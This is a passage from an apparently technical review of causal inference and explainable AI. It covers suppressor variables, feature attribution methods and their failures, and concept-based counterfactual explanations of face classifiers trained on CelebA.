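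Sales calls require more care because part of their effect passes through interactions. If the interactions column is among the controls, double machine learning removes that part from the estimate. To estimate the total effect, one has to drop the column. The data alone may not show whether a correlated column is a confounder, which one should keep, or an effect of the treatment, which one should drop. Dillon and colleagues suggest controlling for it when in doubt, because an unnecessary control usually hides or splits a real effect, while a missing one can make an effect appear where none exists. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) warns that controlling for an effect of the treatment can also open new spurious paths.

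The method fails for discounts. Even with all the other inputs as controls, it estimated a large negative effect, when the true effect is small and positive. Product need affects both the discount and renewal, and no column records it. The variation that remains in both after the first two steps therefore still reflects how much the customer needs the product, so a larger sample would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

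The company would have to measure product need, or something close to it, or else find discounts that do not depend on it. The surest way to get such discounts is to give them to randomly chosen customers. If that is impossible, the company may be able to rely on partial randomness, using an instrumental variable or a regression discontinuity. An instrumental variable shifts the treatment at random without affecting the outcome in any other way. An example is an email that encourages randomly chosen customers to try a feature whose effect the company wants to know. A regression discontinuity uses a sharp cut-off. If only customers who bring in more than $5,000 a month qualify for an offer, the company can compare renewals among customers just above and just below that line, who are otherwise much alike.

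## A feature unrelated to the target that the best classifier still uses

In the renewal data, every input with a misleading score was at least correlated with renewal. A prediction can also depend on an input that is unrelated to the target. This happens when the target affects another input, as pneumonia affects a scan, and the unrelated input helps to show what else affected that input. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give two small examples in *Explainable AI needs formalization* and argue from them that popular attribution methods are unfit for many of their uses.

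### Example A: shared noise

The target y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and there are two features:

x₁ = y + e₁

x₂ = e₂

The noise terms e₁ and e₂ follow a normal distribution with mean zero, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and correlation c. The setup is like having one microphone that records a signal plus the hum of a room and a second that records only the hum.

A classifier that sees only x₂ can do no better than guess. A classifier that sees both features can use x₂ to estimate the noise in x₁. The best estimate of e₁ is k·e₂, where k = c·s₁/s₂ is the slope of a regression of e₁ on e₂. Subtracting the estimate gives

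x₁ − k·x₂ = y + (e₁ − k·e₂)

The remaining noise has variance s₁²(1 − c²) and is independent of x₂, so x₂ has nothing more to contribute. The best classifier predicts the sign of x₁ − k·x₂. Haufe and colleagues scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1:

w₁ = 1/√(1 + k²), w₂ = −k/√(1 + k²)

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, k is about 1.012, so w₁ = 0.703 and w₂ = −0.711. The weight on x₂ is slightly larger in magnitude, even though x₂ on its own carries no information about y. Including x₂ reduces the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.288, which raises the accuracy from 87% with x₁ alone to 97%.

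Haufe and colleagues point out that the weight on such a feature can be arbitrarily high. This is partly because the weight depends on the feature's units. Recording x₂ in metres instead of millimetres multiplies its weight by 1,000. If we first scale both features to unit variance, the weight on x₂ is always smaller than the weight on x₁. In the example, it is 53% as large.

### Example B: two ways of changing a feature

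In Example B, x₂ is again independent of y, but there is no other noise:

x₁ = y − x₂

The best model is h(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂, which always equals y. Since y is statistically independent of x₂, the model's output is too, even though the model uses x₂ to compute it.

For instance, let y be the weight of a parcel in grams. The scale is badly adjusted and shows x₂ grams below zero when empty, so the model adds this offset to the reading, x₁. Suppose a parcel weighs 500 grams and the offset is 20. Someone could change the offset to 50 by typing a new number into the model or by turning the dial on the scale.

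| Situation | Reading x₁ | Offset x₂ | Prediction | True weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 480 | 20 | 500 | 500 |
| Someone types 50 | 480 | 50 | 530 | 500 |
| Someone turns the dial to 50 | 450 | 50 | 500 | 500 |

Typing the number changes only the model's input, so the prediction rises by 30. Turning the dial changes the actual offset, which also lowers the reading. The offset adds 30 to the prediction and the lower reading subtracts 30, so the prediction stays the same. Neither intervention changes the parcel's weight. Haufe and colleagues write that interventions on x₂ would not affect this model's output, because the model is invariant to x₂ "by construction". That is correct for turning the dial but not for typing the number.

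The equations in Example A fit two causal structures that produce the same data but differ in what happens when someone changes x₂ in the world. If x₂ itself contributes to x₁, as the offset does, x₁ shifts by k for each unit of x₂ and the classifier's score stays the same. If x₁ and x₂ share a cause, such as hum from a power line that both microphones pick up, someone could muffle the second microphone alone, and the score would change just as if they had typed in a different number for x₂.

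### Suppressor variables

Haufe and colleagues call x₂ a suppressor variable, meaning a feature that has no statistical association with the target but is related to a feature that has one. The graph of Example B is

y → x₁ ← x₂

Here x₁ is a collider. Although x₂ alone carries no information about y, it becomes informative once x₁ is known, and a model that has both columns can use x₂ to help predict y.

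A suppressor can be an ordinary medical variable, such as age. Suppose that a disease is associated with blood pressure but not with age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model must use the patient's age to determine whether a reading is high. *cc-Shapley* gives a similar numerical example. A patient's blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate at breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of patients and is unrelated to how much carbohydrate they eat at breakfast.

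Suppose two patients both have a reading of 140. One ate 20 grams of carbohydrate, so we would expect a reading of 93 without diabetes and 133 with it, and the probability of diabetes is above 99%. The other ate 100 grams, so the expected readings are 125 and 165, and the probability is about 2%. For the same reading, an accurate model must therefore predict a lower probability of diabetes when the recorded breakfast is larger. Shapley values computed from conditional averages then give a large breakfast a negative score, which a careless reader could take to mean that it protects against diabetes.

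A suppressor is unrelated to the target, unlike the hospital mark in the earlier example, which was correlated with the disease. *Feature salience* (2026) describes a watermark that is unrelated to an image's class but overlaps the object in it. The best model still uses the watermark, in order to subtract it from the object. A heat map that highlights a watermark therefore does not show whether the model relies on a spurious correlation or is subtracting the watermark.

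### The statistical association property

A feature attribution method has the statistical association property if it gives non-zero scores only to features that are statistically associated with the target. The features do not have to cause the target. Bug reports are associated with renewal, so a method with this property could still give them a high score.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for the scores that common methods give in Example A. The table applies these formulas to the classifier with weights 0.703 and −0.711.

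| Method | What it computes | Result for the suppressor x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the model's score | −0.71 |
| LIME | Weights of a linear model fitted to h near one input | Roughly proportional to −0.71 |
| Partial dependence, and SHAP with marginal averages | Average score after setting x₂ | −0.71 times x₂ |
| SHAP with conditional averages | Average score among cases that share the fixed values | Generally non-zero, and also depends on x₁ |
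| Permutation importance | Rise in squared error after shuffling one feature | 0.51 (1.91 for x₁) |
| Pixel flipping | Rise in squared error after removing one feature | 0.25 (1.02 for x₁) |
| Integrated gradients | Slopes added up between a baseline and the input | Non-zero unless x₂ equals its baseline |
| Counterfactual explanation | Smallest change that reaches the decision boundary | Changes x₂ as well as x₁ |
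| Pattern | Covariance between a feature and the score | 0 |
| M-plot and FIRM | Average score among cases with a given x₂ | 0 |

For example, the point on the decision boundary nearest to the input (1.5, 0.5) is about (1.01, 1.00). The counterfactual explanation is therefore to lower x₁ by 0.49 and raise x₂ by 0.50.

The methods that give x₂ a zero do so because they compare observed cases on one feature at a time, and the score is independent of x₂. Shapley values based on the share of variance explained were zero when Wilming and colleagues took all the weights from the two-feature model, but non-zero when they used a separate model for each subset of features.

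These are proofs by counterexample, so a single case is enough to show that a method lacks the property. One case doesn't show how often suppressors distort explanations in practice, and a zero in the table doesn't prove that a method has the property on other data. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that various methods failed to reject suppressors in simulated data, which agrees with the formulas. The paper also acknowledged that suppressors' effect on real explanations is hard to estimate and may vary between applications.

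Researchers often call an explanation faithful if removing the features it highlights makes the model less accurate. This check does not help in Example A, where removing the suppressor x₂ reduces the accuracy from 97% to 87%, so a method that highlights x₂ passes.

### Whether an explanation of the model must refer to the target

People use explanations to check models, make discoveries and choose interventions. Haufe and colleagues argue that all these uses assume the statistical association property, which means that any feature an explanation marks as important is statistically associated with the target. A radiologist who learns that a cancer model relies on tissue unrelated to cancer may reject the model, even if the tissue only helps it correct for noise. A geneticist may mistake a feature of this kind, called a suppressor, for a risk gene. A hospital that acts on a suppressor may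 change the prediction without changing the patient's condition.

One can reply that an explanation of h is correct if it describes what h responds to. The model in Example B responds equally strongly to x₁ and x₂, so a score of zero for x₂ would misdescribe it. The sensitivity axiom, which Haufe and colleagues quote from the original paper on integrated gradients, requires a non-zero score for a feature if changing that feature alone from its baseline changes the prediction. In Example B, the axiom therefore requires a non-zero score for x₂, while the statistical association property requires a score of zero, so no method can satisfy both.

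The reply is convincing for questions about the behaviour of h. Suppose a company installs the classifier from Example A at a new site, where the noise in the two features has the same variances but is no longer correlated. Subtracting k·x₂ now adds noise instead of removing it, and accuracy drops from 97% to 81%, below the 87% that x₁ alone would give. An engineer looking for the fault needs to know that the model uses x₂, and a score of zero would hide this. The engineer would need the same information if the sensor for x₂ broke.

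Haufe and colleagues' argument is stronger for discovery and for interventions on y, because a correct report about h can be irrelevant to the question. But association with the target is only a minimum requirement, which the hospital mark meets without having any effect on pneumonia.

Checking a model for discrimination raises both questions. Suppose ability does not differ between two groups of job applicants, but a test understates the ability of one group by a fixed amount. This is Example B, with ability as y and the understatement as x₂. A model that adds the missing points back makes predictions independent of group membership, yet changing the group recorded for one applicant changes that applicant's prediction. A regulator would want to know both facts, and a single importance score can't capture them.

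Haufe and colleagues accept part of the reply. They write that a developer who wants to remove unused columns may need to know which features a model uses, and that no single explanation can serve developers, doctors and regulators. Their remaining criticism is that a list of used features does not explain why the model uses them. The weights 1 and −1 can cancel shared noise, as they do here, or combine two independent pieces of evidence about y, and telling which requires knowing the distribution of the data.

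The property also has a weakness of its own, because it considers each feature separately. Let x₁ and x₂ each be 1 or −1 at random, and let y be their product. Together they determine y, but neither is associated with y on its own, so a method with the property must give both a score of zero. *cc-Shapley*, which Haufe wrote with Jörg Martin, raises this objection to one-at-a-time measures. (Its printed example uses the values 0 and 1, for which the product is in fact correlated with each feature.)

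The paper proposes keeping the other features in the calculation but setting them by intervention. In the breakfast example, it calculates the probability of diabetes given the breakfast and a glucose reading that someone has imposed, instead of one that was observed. An imposed reading does not depend on diabetes or breakfast, so the size of the breakfast carries no information about diabetes and its score is zero. The calculation needs a causal graph of the world. Its result describes y rather than h, so it avoids the suppressor problem by answering a different question.

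Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, draws a distinction that can be used to state the disagreement. The structural causal model of the world is used to answer questions such as why most successful applicants are male, while the structural causal model of the predictor is used to answer questions about its weights and internal workings. In these terms, typing a new offset is an intervention in the predictor's model, while turning the dial is an intervention in the world's model, and working out how the dial affects the prediction requires joining the two models.

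The paper also proves that the true causal model is sufficient for accurate and complete answers to six types of question about data, models and decisions, and that it is necessary if any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the questions. Both results follow fairly directly from Karimi's definition of an accurate answer as one that matches the true causal model. He calls them a "normative ideal" and accepts that correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns, biases or anomalies. The framework makes it easier to say which question an explanation answers, but someone still has to find out which question the user is asking.

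### Removing the correlations from the data

Pattern, which Haufe and others proposed in 2014, replaces each weight of a linear model with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. This gives the suppressor in Example A a score of zero, but it can also give a high score to a feature the model ignores. In the earlier example of a model that responds to a shadow and ignores fluid, Pattern would give fluid a high score because pneumonia causes both signs.

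Suppressors depend on correlations between features, so another approach is to remove these correlations before training. Whitening does this with a linear transformation that makes the features uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested five transformations, four of them whitening methods in the strict sense, with 16 attribution methods on a linear model, a multilayer perceptron and a convolutional network.

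The test images were 8 × 8 pixels and contained shapes made of four squares. In the simplest task, the model had to tell a T from an L. In the others, the shapes were multiplied with the background, were moved and rotated, or appeared together, each with a positive or negative sign, and the combination of signs determined the class. Each dataset had 10,000 images. The background was either independent noise or smoothed noise, in which nearby pixels are correlated and can act as suppressors. A good explanation should highlight only the pixels of the shapes.

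Smoothing the noise made the explanations worse. Sphering, symmetric orthogonalisation and optimal signal preservation, which are closely related transformations, brought average scores nearly back to the level for independent noise. The gains varied between attribution methods. There was less improvement from Cholesky whitening, which processes the pixels in order, and from partial regression, which replaces each feature with the part that the other features can't predict.

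The theory for two features gives a different ranking. Clark and colleagues revisited Example A with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and found that only partial regression reduced the suppressor's weight to zero. In their setting, with both features scaled to unit variance, the suppressor's original weight is 57% of x₁'s, and sphering lowers this to 37%. Partial regression works because it turns x₁ into x₁ − k·x₂, which is already the score of the best classifier. With many pixels and even more sources of signal and noise, the transformed features are still mixtures, and partial regression loses its advantage.

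Even with two features, whitening succeeds only partly, because the new first feature contains x₂. Changing the recorded value of x₂ still changes the prediction, but the explanation no longer shows this. Whitening also requires training a new model on the transformed data, as Clark and colleagues did for each transformation, so it can't explain a model already in use.

### Correcting explanations of non-linear models

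Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, leave the model as it is and correct the explanation. Their method, PatternLocal, works in three steps:

1. Fit a linear model to the outputs of h around the input, for example with LIME.
2. Apply this linear model to the training data, giving more weight to cases near the input.
3. Score each feature by its covariance with the linear model's output, divided by the variance of that output plus a penalty.

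They use the linear model's output rather than y because scores based on y "would explain the task, not the model". They thus accept part of the reply about h but still try to give suppressors a score of zero.

In their small example, s₁, s₂ and d are independent, the features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and y is the sign of s₁·s₂. The best classifier uses x₃ to remove d from the other two features. The local weights satisfy w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0, which makes the covariance between x₃ and the linear model's output zero. However, this derivation uses the covariances of the whole population. Within a very small neighbourhood the features are nearly uncorrelated, and the method returns the original weights up to a common factor. It can remove suppressors only if the neighbourhood is wide enough to include the correlations that create them.

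PatternLocal also gives non-zero scores to x₁ and x₂, although neither is associated with y on its own. This seems right, since the two features together carry all the information about y, but it violates the statistical association property as Haufe and colleagues define it.

Gjølbye and colleagues used 40,000 images of the same kinds of shapes at 64 × 64 pixels. When the class depended on the combination of two shapes, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods, and its results stayed stable as the background noise became more correlated, while theirs got worse. When the shapes moved and rotated over smoothed noise, PatternLocal beat the other attribution methods but did no better than edge detectors, which find sharp boundaries in an image without using the model.

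Another test used brain scans with artificial lesions, with 2,500 images each for training, validation and testing. A convolutional network had to distinguish compact lesions from irregular ones. The heat maps were scored on two measures, and lower is better for both. The earth mover's distance reflects how much of a heat map's importance must be moved, and how far, to match the true lesions. The other measure is the share of importance that falls outside the lesions.

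| Method | Distance, all scores | Distance, scores above 0.9 only | Share outside, all scores | Share outside, scores above 0.9 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.969 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 0.971 | 0.976 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.894 | 0.538 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.102 | 0.158 | 0.898 | 0.554 |
| Sobel edge detector | 0.137 | 0.276 | 0.950 | 1.000 |

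Counting all scores, PatternLocal did worse than integrated gradients and even the edge detector. When Gjølbye and colleagues kept only scores above 0.9, out of a maximum of 1, PatternLocal had the shortest distance, but 83% of its importance still lay outside the lesions. Integrated gradients placed a smaller share outside them, although its results varied widely between images. These results show that PatternLocal improves on LIME, the method it corrects, but they don't support the paper's conclusion that it consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks.

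Part of the imprecision arises because PatternLocal and LIME score whole image regions, and a lesion can cross the border between two regions. The comparison may favour PatternLocal, because Gjølbye and colleagues tuned its settings on images with known lesion locations, while several competing methods had no settings to tune. A doctor explaining a real diagnosis does not have such images.

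## Photographs of faces: the target as one of the causes of the image

Heat maps assign scores to pixels or regions of an image, but someone who wants to know why a model classified a person as young would rather have an explanation based on concepts such as grey hair or wrinkles. Bjøru and colleagues explain image classifiers this way, by asking how a prediction would have changed if a concept had been different. In their main example, the classifier predicts whether a person is young. Being young also affects how the person looks in the photograph, so the target is itself one of the concepts that can explain the prediction.

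### From concepts to a prediction

The framework has three parts:

- a structural causal model of the concepts z, in which age might affect hair colour, for example
- a generator α that turns the concepts and some residual factors w into an image, x = α(z, w)
- the classifier h, which turns the image into a prediction, ŷ = h(x)

The residual factors cover everything in the image that no concept describes, such as the background. Leaving out the arrows among the concepts, the graph is

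z → x → ŷ, and w → x

Interventions apply only to the concepts. An analyst could also edit the pixels directly, but that would break their causal link to the concepts, so the analyst would learn nothing about hair or age. Only the arrow from x to ŷ is known in advance. The analyst has to model the other arrows, which represent causal relations in the world.

The generator must also work in reverse, recovering z and w from a photograph. The analyst can then keep w, change a concept and generate the photograph that would have resulted. This photograph is a counterfactual because it shows a particular person differently from how they actually look.

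### Two positions for the true attribute

Bjøru and colleagues separate the prediction ŷ from the true attribute y. A classifier that outputs "young" for every photograph illustrates why, since its output is the same whatever the person's age. The prediction and the attribute would remain distinct even if the classifier were always right, because retouching a photograph can change the prediction but not the person's age.

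In the framework, the target y can be a concept that influences the image, such as age, or an effect of such concepts. For example, age affects both a person's face and whether they have retired. If retiring does not itself change the face, making someone retire would not change a classifier's prediction of retirement, however accurate the classifier was. Likewise, the disease had no effect on the output of the model that recognised the hospital.

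Bjøru and colleagues treat youth as a cause of the image, so they can ask what the classifier would have returned for a young person if that person had been old.

### The causal model of age and appearance

The photographs come from CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Bjøru and colleagues trained a 50-layer neural network to predict the attribute Young, and its accuracy was above 80%. For the explanation, they chose the attributes that correlate most with Young, including grey hair, glasses, make-up and gender.

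Bjøru and colleagues drew the graph using software that looks for dependence between pairs of concepts in the data and takes the direction of each arrow from an expert, in this case a large language model. They also ruled out any link between Young and Gender, because they considered the correlation between the two in CelebA a spurious feature of the dataset. In the resulting graph, Young affects grey hair and glasses, and Gender affects grey hair and make-up.

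A graph alone can't determine what would have happened to a particular person, so each concept also needs a function. Grey hair depends on two binary variables, which allows 16 possible functions. Bjøru and colleagues excluded implausible ones, such as having grey hair when young but not when old, and chose the shares of the others to match the data:

| Who has grey hair | Share of people who follow this rule |
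|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.774 |
| Men when old | 0.151 |
| Everyone when old | 0.071 |
| Men at any age, women when old | 0.003 |
| Everyone at any age | 0.001 |

The first row means that about three quarters of people would never go grey. The share is this high because few celebrities in the dataset have grey hair, and Bjøru and colleagues suggest changing the shares if the explanation should match the general population.

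The table determines how likely do(Young = 0) is to turn a person's hair grey. Any rule except the last could apply to a young woman without grey hair, and these rules have a total probability of 0.999. Two of them would give her grey hair in old age, so the intervention turns her hair grey with probability (0.071 + 0.003) / 0.999, or 0.074. For a young man without grey hair, the same calculation gives (0.151 + 0.071) / 0.996, or 0.223. The intervention changes the probability of glasses in a similar way, but does not change gender or make-up.

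### Computing the probability of sufficiency

The probability of sufficiency, a quantity that Judea Pearl defined, concerns cases in which neither a possible cause nor its outcome occurred. It is the probability that the cause would have produced the outcome. For someone whom h classifies as young (ŷ = 1), the probability that old age would have been sufficient for the opposite prediction is

P(ŷ_do(Young = 0) = 0 | x, ŷ = 1)

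The subscript marks the prediction that h would have made after the intervention. The calculation has five steps:

1. Take the person's concepts from the dataset and use them to narrow down the rules that this person might follow.
2. Set Young to 0, and keep the concepts that age does not affect.
3. List the possible combinations of grey hair and glasses, with their probabilities.
4. Generate an image for each combination and run h on it.
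5. Add up the probabilities of the combinations that h classifies as old.

For the fourth step, Bjøru and colleagues trained StarGAN, a network that takes a photograph and a list of concept values and returns an altered photograph. It learns to produce images in which other classifiers recognise the requested concepts and from which it can reconstruct the original.

Earlier work had used generators in a similar way. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) generates pairs of images that differ in one concept but share the class label and all other factors. *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (2022) calculates probabilities of sufficiency and necessity for attributes such as baldness. Bjøru and colleagues do not hold the class label fixed, because Young is one of the concepts they want to change.

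One photograph, of a young woman with make-up but no glasses or grey hair, shows why the links between concepts matter. When StarGAN made her look old without adding glasses or grey hair, h still classified her as young. When it also added either or both, h classified her as old. The probability of sufficiency is therefore the probability that she would have had grey hair, glasses or both if she had been old, which is 0.121 in the full model. Grey hair accounts for 0.074 of this, by the calculation above, and glasses without grey hair for the other 0.047.

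If the concepts were independent, ageing would add neither grey hair nor glasses. Only the first altered image would count, and the probability would be 0.

Other functions would also fit the data, giving values from 0.121 to 0.138. A model with only probabilities and no functions can estimate a slightly different quantity. It draws hair and glasses afresh for an old woman, without accounting for the fact that this woman currently has neither, and gives 0.137. The results differ little here, but Bjøru and colleagues warn that for rare observations the range can extend from 0 to 1. Two models that fit the data equally well could then give opposite explanations, both with apparent certainty.

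### Results for groups

A group's probability of sufficiency is the average over its members. The groups below contain people whom h classified as young and who did not already have the new concept value.

| Change | Probability that the prediction becomes "old" |
|---|---|
| Young to old | 0.972 |
| Adding grey hair | 0.318 |
| Adding grey hair, men only | 0.580 |
| Adding grey hair, women only | 0.181 |
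| Adding glasses | 0.002 |
| Removing make-up | 0.000 |

The figures for grey hair come from 519 men and 986 women in a test set of 2,000 photographs. Glasses alone almost never changed the prediction, but grey hair was more effective on people who already wore them. It was sufficient for 81% of men with glasses and 56% of men without. Only 43 men and 15 women wore glasses, so the difference is uncertain.

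Bjøru and colleagues suggest that the high value for grey hair could prompt a closer look at the classifier before anyone uses it. The difference between men and women deserves the same attention, although the classifier may not be responsible for all of it. The rules above imply that about 22% of older men in CelebA have grey hair, compared with about 7% of older women, so StarGAN had fewer examples of grey-haired women to learn from. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that StarGAN's images with grey hair were comparatively poor, probably because the dataset is unbalanced.

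### The target's effect and the classifier's error rates

A causal concept effect is the difference that setting a concept makes to the average prediction. For the target, it is

effect of y = P(ŷ = 1 | do(y = 1)) − P(ŷ = 1 | do(y = 0))

Suppose that y has no causes in common with the other concepts or with the residual factors, and that none of these causes y. There is then no back-door path from y to ŷ, so we can replace setting y with observing it:

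effect of y = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 0)

The first term is the true-positive rate, the share of young people the classifier labels as young. The second is the false-positive rate, the share of old people it labels as young. Anyone with a test set can compute both without a generator.

A classifier that always answers "young" gives that answer at a rate of 1 both for people who are young and for people who aren't, so youth has no effect on its predictions. But it would be right 78% of the time if 78% of the photographs showed young people. For a perfect classifier, the effect of youth is 1.

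If age and gender are correlated, the simple difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates can be a wrong estimate of the effect of youth on the classifier's output. Suppose that half the photographs show women, of whom 80% are young, and half show men, of whom 50% are young. The classifier calls 95% of young women and 40% of old women young, compared with 85% of young men and 10% of old men. The effect of youth is then 0.55 for women and 0.75 for men, or 0.65 on average. Pooling everyone gives a true-positive rate of 0.912 and a false-positive rate of 0.186, a difference of 0.726. This is too high because the young people are more often women, and the classifier is more likely to call women young at any age. If gender is the only source of confounding, averaging the differences within each gender gives the correct effect.

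The error rates can also serve as a check on the value of 0.972. Without confounding, if all the young people became old, the classifier would call a share of 1 − FPR of them old, where FPR is the false-positive rate. Those who switch from "young" to "old" can't exceed this share, and they all come from the people whom the classifier now calls young, a share equal to the true-positive rate (TPR). It follows that

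probability of sufficiency ≤ (1 − FPR) / TPR

For example, with a true-positive rate of 0.95, a value of 0.972 is possible only if the classifier mistakes at most 7.7% of old people for young ones. An overall accuracy above 80% does not guarantee an error rate that low. If the classifier makes this mistake more often, StarGAN must be generating old faces that are easier to recognise than real ones. That would not be surprising, since its training rewards images that classifiers recognise.

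### What a large effect leaves open

Setting the concept Young changes every visible sign of age together, so two classifiers could both have a value near 1 for it even if one relied on wrinkles and the other on the hairline.

The calculation with independent concepts makes people look older without adding grey hair or glasses, and gives a value of 0.966 instead of 0.972. Most of the effect therefore doesn't require either of them. This doesn't show that the classifier ignores hair colour, because grey hair alone was sufficient for 32% of people, and leaving out one sign changes little when several would each be enough. The remaining signs include wrinkles and bags under the eyes, but the concepts in the graph can't separate their contributions.

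Bjøru and colleagues use this example to argue for measuring total effects. If Young is the only concept in the graph, its whole effect on the image is direct. If grey hair and glasses are added, part of the effect passes through them. If every physical feature had a concept, none of the effect would be direct. The total effect is the same in all three graphs, but the direct effect ranges from all of it to none, depending on which concepts the analyst includes.

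Bjøru and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the regions that most favour the predicted class, to two photographs of people classified as young. It highlighted the chin for the man and the area around the eyes for the woman. For the woman in the earlier example, whom h still classified as young after StarGAN had made her look older, it highlighted the forehead and chin. None of these maps shows what in the region mattered, or what would have changed the prediction.

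### Predicting attractiveness

A second classifier predicts CelebA's attribute Attractive. Its graph includes youth, gender and make-up, along with six concepts that have no effects on other concepts: a five o'clock shadow, arched eyebrows, bushy eyebrows, a big nose, a pointy nose and a smile. Attractive is not one of the six, and Bjøru and colleagues report no intervention on it, so the graph seems to omit the target. By contrast, *Causal Concept Graph Models*, by Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, presents a discovered graph that includes Attractive alongside heavy make-up, smiling and big lips.

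Where attractiveness belongs in the causal graph depends on what the attribute means. If it is a property of the person that results from features such as the nose and eyebrows, it is an effect of concepts that also shape the image. But annotators assigned the attribute after looking at the photograph, so the image causes the recorded label, just as an image of a skin lesion causes a dermatologist's verdict.

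For attractiveness, the only thing to predict may be people's judgments of the photograph. Changing the photograph can then affect both the prediction and the target, though not necessarily to the same extent.

The label for Young is also an annotator's answer to a photograph, and StarGAN learned from these labels, not from birth dates. When an analyst sets Young to 0, StarGAN draws a face that annotators would not call young, which may differ from how the person will look in old age. The link with error rates also holds only if we measure errors against the true attribute. Suppose annotators call 90% of young people and 20% of old people young. A classifier that reproduces their answers perfectly has a true-positive rate of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0 against the labels, but the effect of actual age on its predictions is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

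Make-up is the only concept in the attractiveness graph for which Bjøru and colleagues report the result of ignoring its effects on other concepts. In the graph, make-up makes noses look pointier and eyebrows more arched. Among young women without make-up whom the classifier classified as unattractive, adding make-up was sufficient to change the prediction with probability 0.410. Ignoring the effects on nose and eyebrows lowered this probability to 0.353, below the range of 0.401 to 0.442 that the data allow.

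### Arched eyebrows and TCAV

Bjøru and colleagues compared their scores with those from TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a widely used method that needs neither a causal graph nor a generator. For arched eyebrows, it works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on images with and without arched eyebrows, and record the activations, the numbers that an inner layer of the network produces.
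2. Fit a linear model that separates the two sets of activations. Its coefficients define a direction, the concept activation vector.
3. For each image of interest, calculate whether a small step in this direction would raise the network's score for "attractive".
4. Report the share of images for which it would.

They reversed the direction to represent removing a concept. Both sets of scores below are for people the classifier labeled unattractive, and the sufficiency scores cover only the young people in that group.

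| Change | TCAV, women | TCAV, men | Sufficiency, women | Sufficiency, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add arched eyebrows | 0.995 | 0.977 | 0.034 | 0.003 |
| Remove arched eyebrows | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.085 | 0.214 |
| Add bushy eyebrows | 0.182 | 0.292 | 0.177 | 0.109 |
| Remove bushy eyebrows | 0.835 | 0.796 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Remove a big nose | 0.745 | 0.714 | 0.574 | 0.147 |
| Add a pointy nose | 0.660 | 0.646 | 0.350 | 0.306 |

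According to TCAV, adding arched eyebrows is the most helpful change for both men and women, but according to the sufficiency scores, it almost never helps. By those scores, the best change is removing a big nose for women and adding a pointy nose for men.

The two methods disagree partly because they measure different things. TCAV counts how often the score would rise, however slightly. A change that raised everyone's score by a tiny amount would have a TCAV score of 1, even if it changed no predictions. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) make the related criticism, in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, that sensitivity to a concept does not show whether the concept is necessary or sufficient for the output.

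This can explain why adding arched eyebrows rarely changes a prediction, but not why removing them does so for 21% of men. TCAV implies that removal would lower the score for nearly all of them. The results for bushy eyebrows show the same conflict. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that TCAV is confounded because it learns the direction from observed photographs, in which people with arched eyebrows may also differ in other respects, such as make-up. The direction can then reflect these other concepts too. They argue that StarGAN changes only the eyebrows.

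That explanation is plausible, but it depends on StarGAN changing nothing else, which Bjøru and colleagues checked only by looking at its images. One reason for doubt is that adding a five o'clock shadow changed the classifier's prediction to attractive for 14% of unattractive young women. They report no score for removing a shadow from women, presumably because none of the women had one. StarGAN's training data therefore probably included very few women with a five o'clock shadow, and the altered faces may have differed in other ways.

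Canizales and colleagues erase concepts from the network's activations, without generating images, and check whether the prediction changes. They also look for the smallest sets of concepts that are jointly sufficient or necessary, which would suit the photograph where grey hair or glasses had to accompany the other signs of age. But erasing one concept can change the strength of others, so confounding between concepts remains a concern. The method also measures the network's response to altered activations, which may differ from its response to a person with different eyebrows.

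### How far the assumptions hold

The framework assumes that the concepts z are independent of the residual factors w. *From Black-box to Causal-box* (Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim) gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose that smiling changes two features of a photograph, the mouth, which belongs to the concept, and perhaps creases around the eyes, which end up in w. One classifier responds to the mouth and another to the creases. They always agree on real photographs because the two features always occur together. Suppose both classify a smiling person as attractive. If that person had not been smiling and w had stayed fixed, the first classifier's prediction would have changed and the second's would not.

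Hwang and colleagues prove that, for classifiers that work from pixels, such questions cannot be answered from observational data, whatever the causal graph. Access to the trained classifier helps because an analyst can run it on new images. But someone still has to decide whether the creases should disappear along with the smile, and a generator can't learn which is right from photographs in which the two always occur together.

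Using concepts as inputs instead of pixels does not fully solve the problem. Smiling also raises the cheekbones, and we cannot tell from the data how high a particular smiling person's cheekbones would be without the smile. Hwang and colleagues show that a predictor can be used to answer questions about smiling from observational data only if it uses no effects of smiling, which may make it less accurate. Because of the same uncertainty, Bjøru and colleagues report some of their results as ranges.

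The independence of z and w is hard to defend in the face examples. Most of CelebA's 40 attributes are not in the graphs and so belong to w, but many, such as baldness, are surely related to age or gender. Bjøru and colleagues also used the original photograph as w, which violates the assumption because the photograph already shows the concepts. They rely on StarGAN to replace every trace of the old values.

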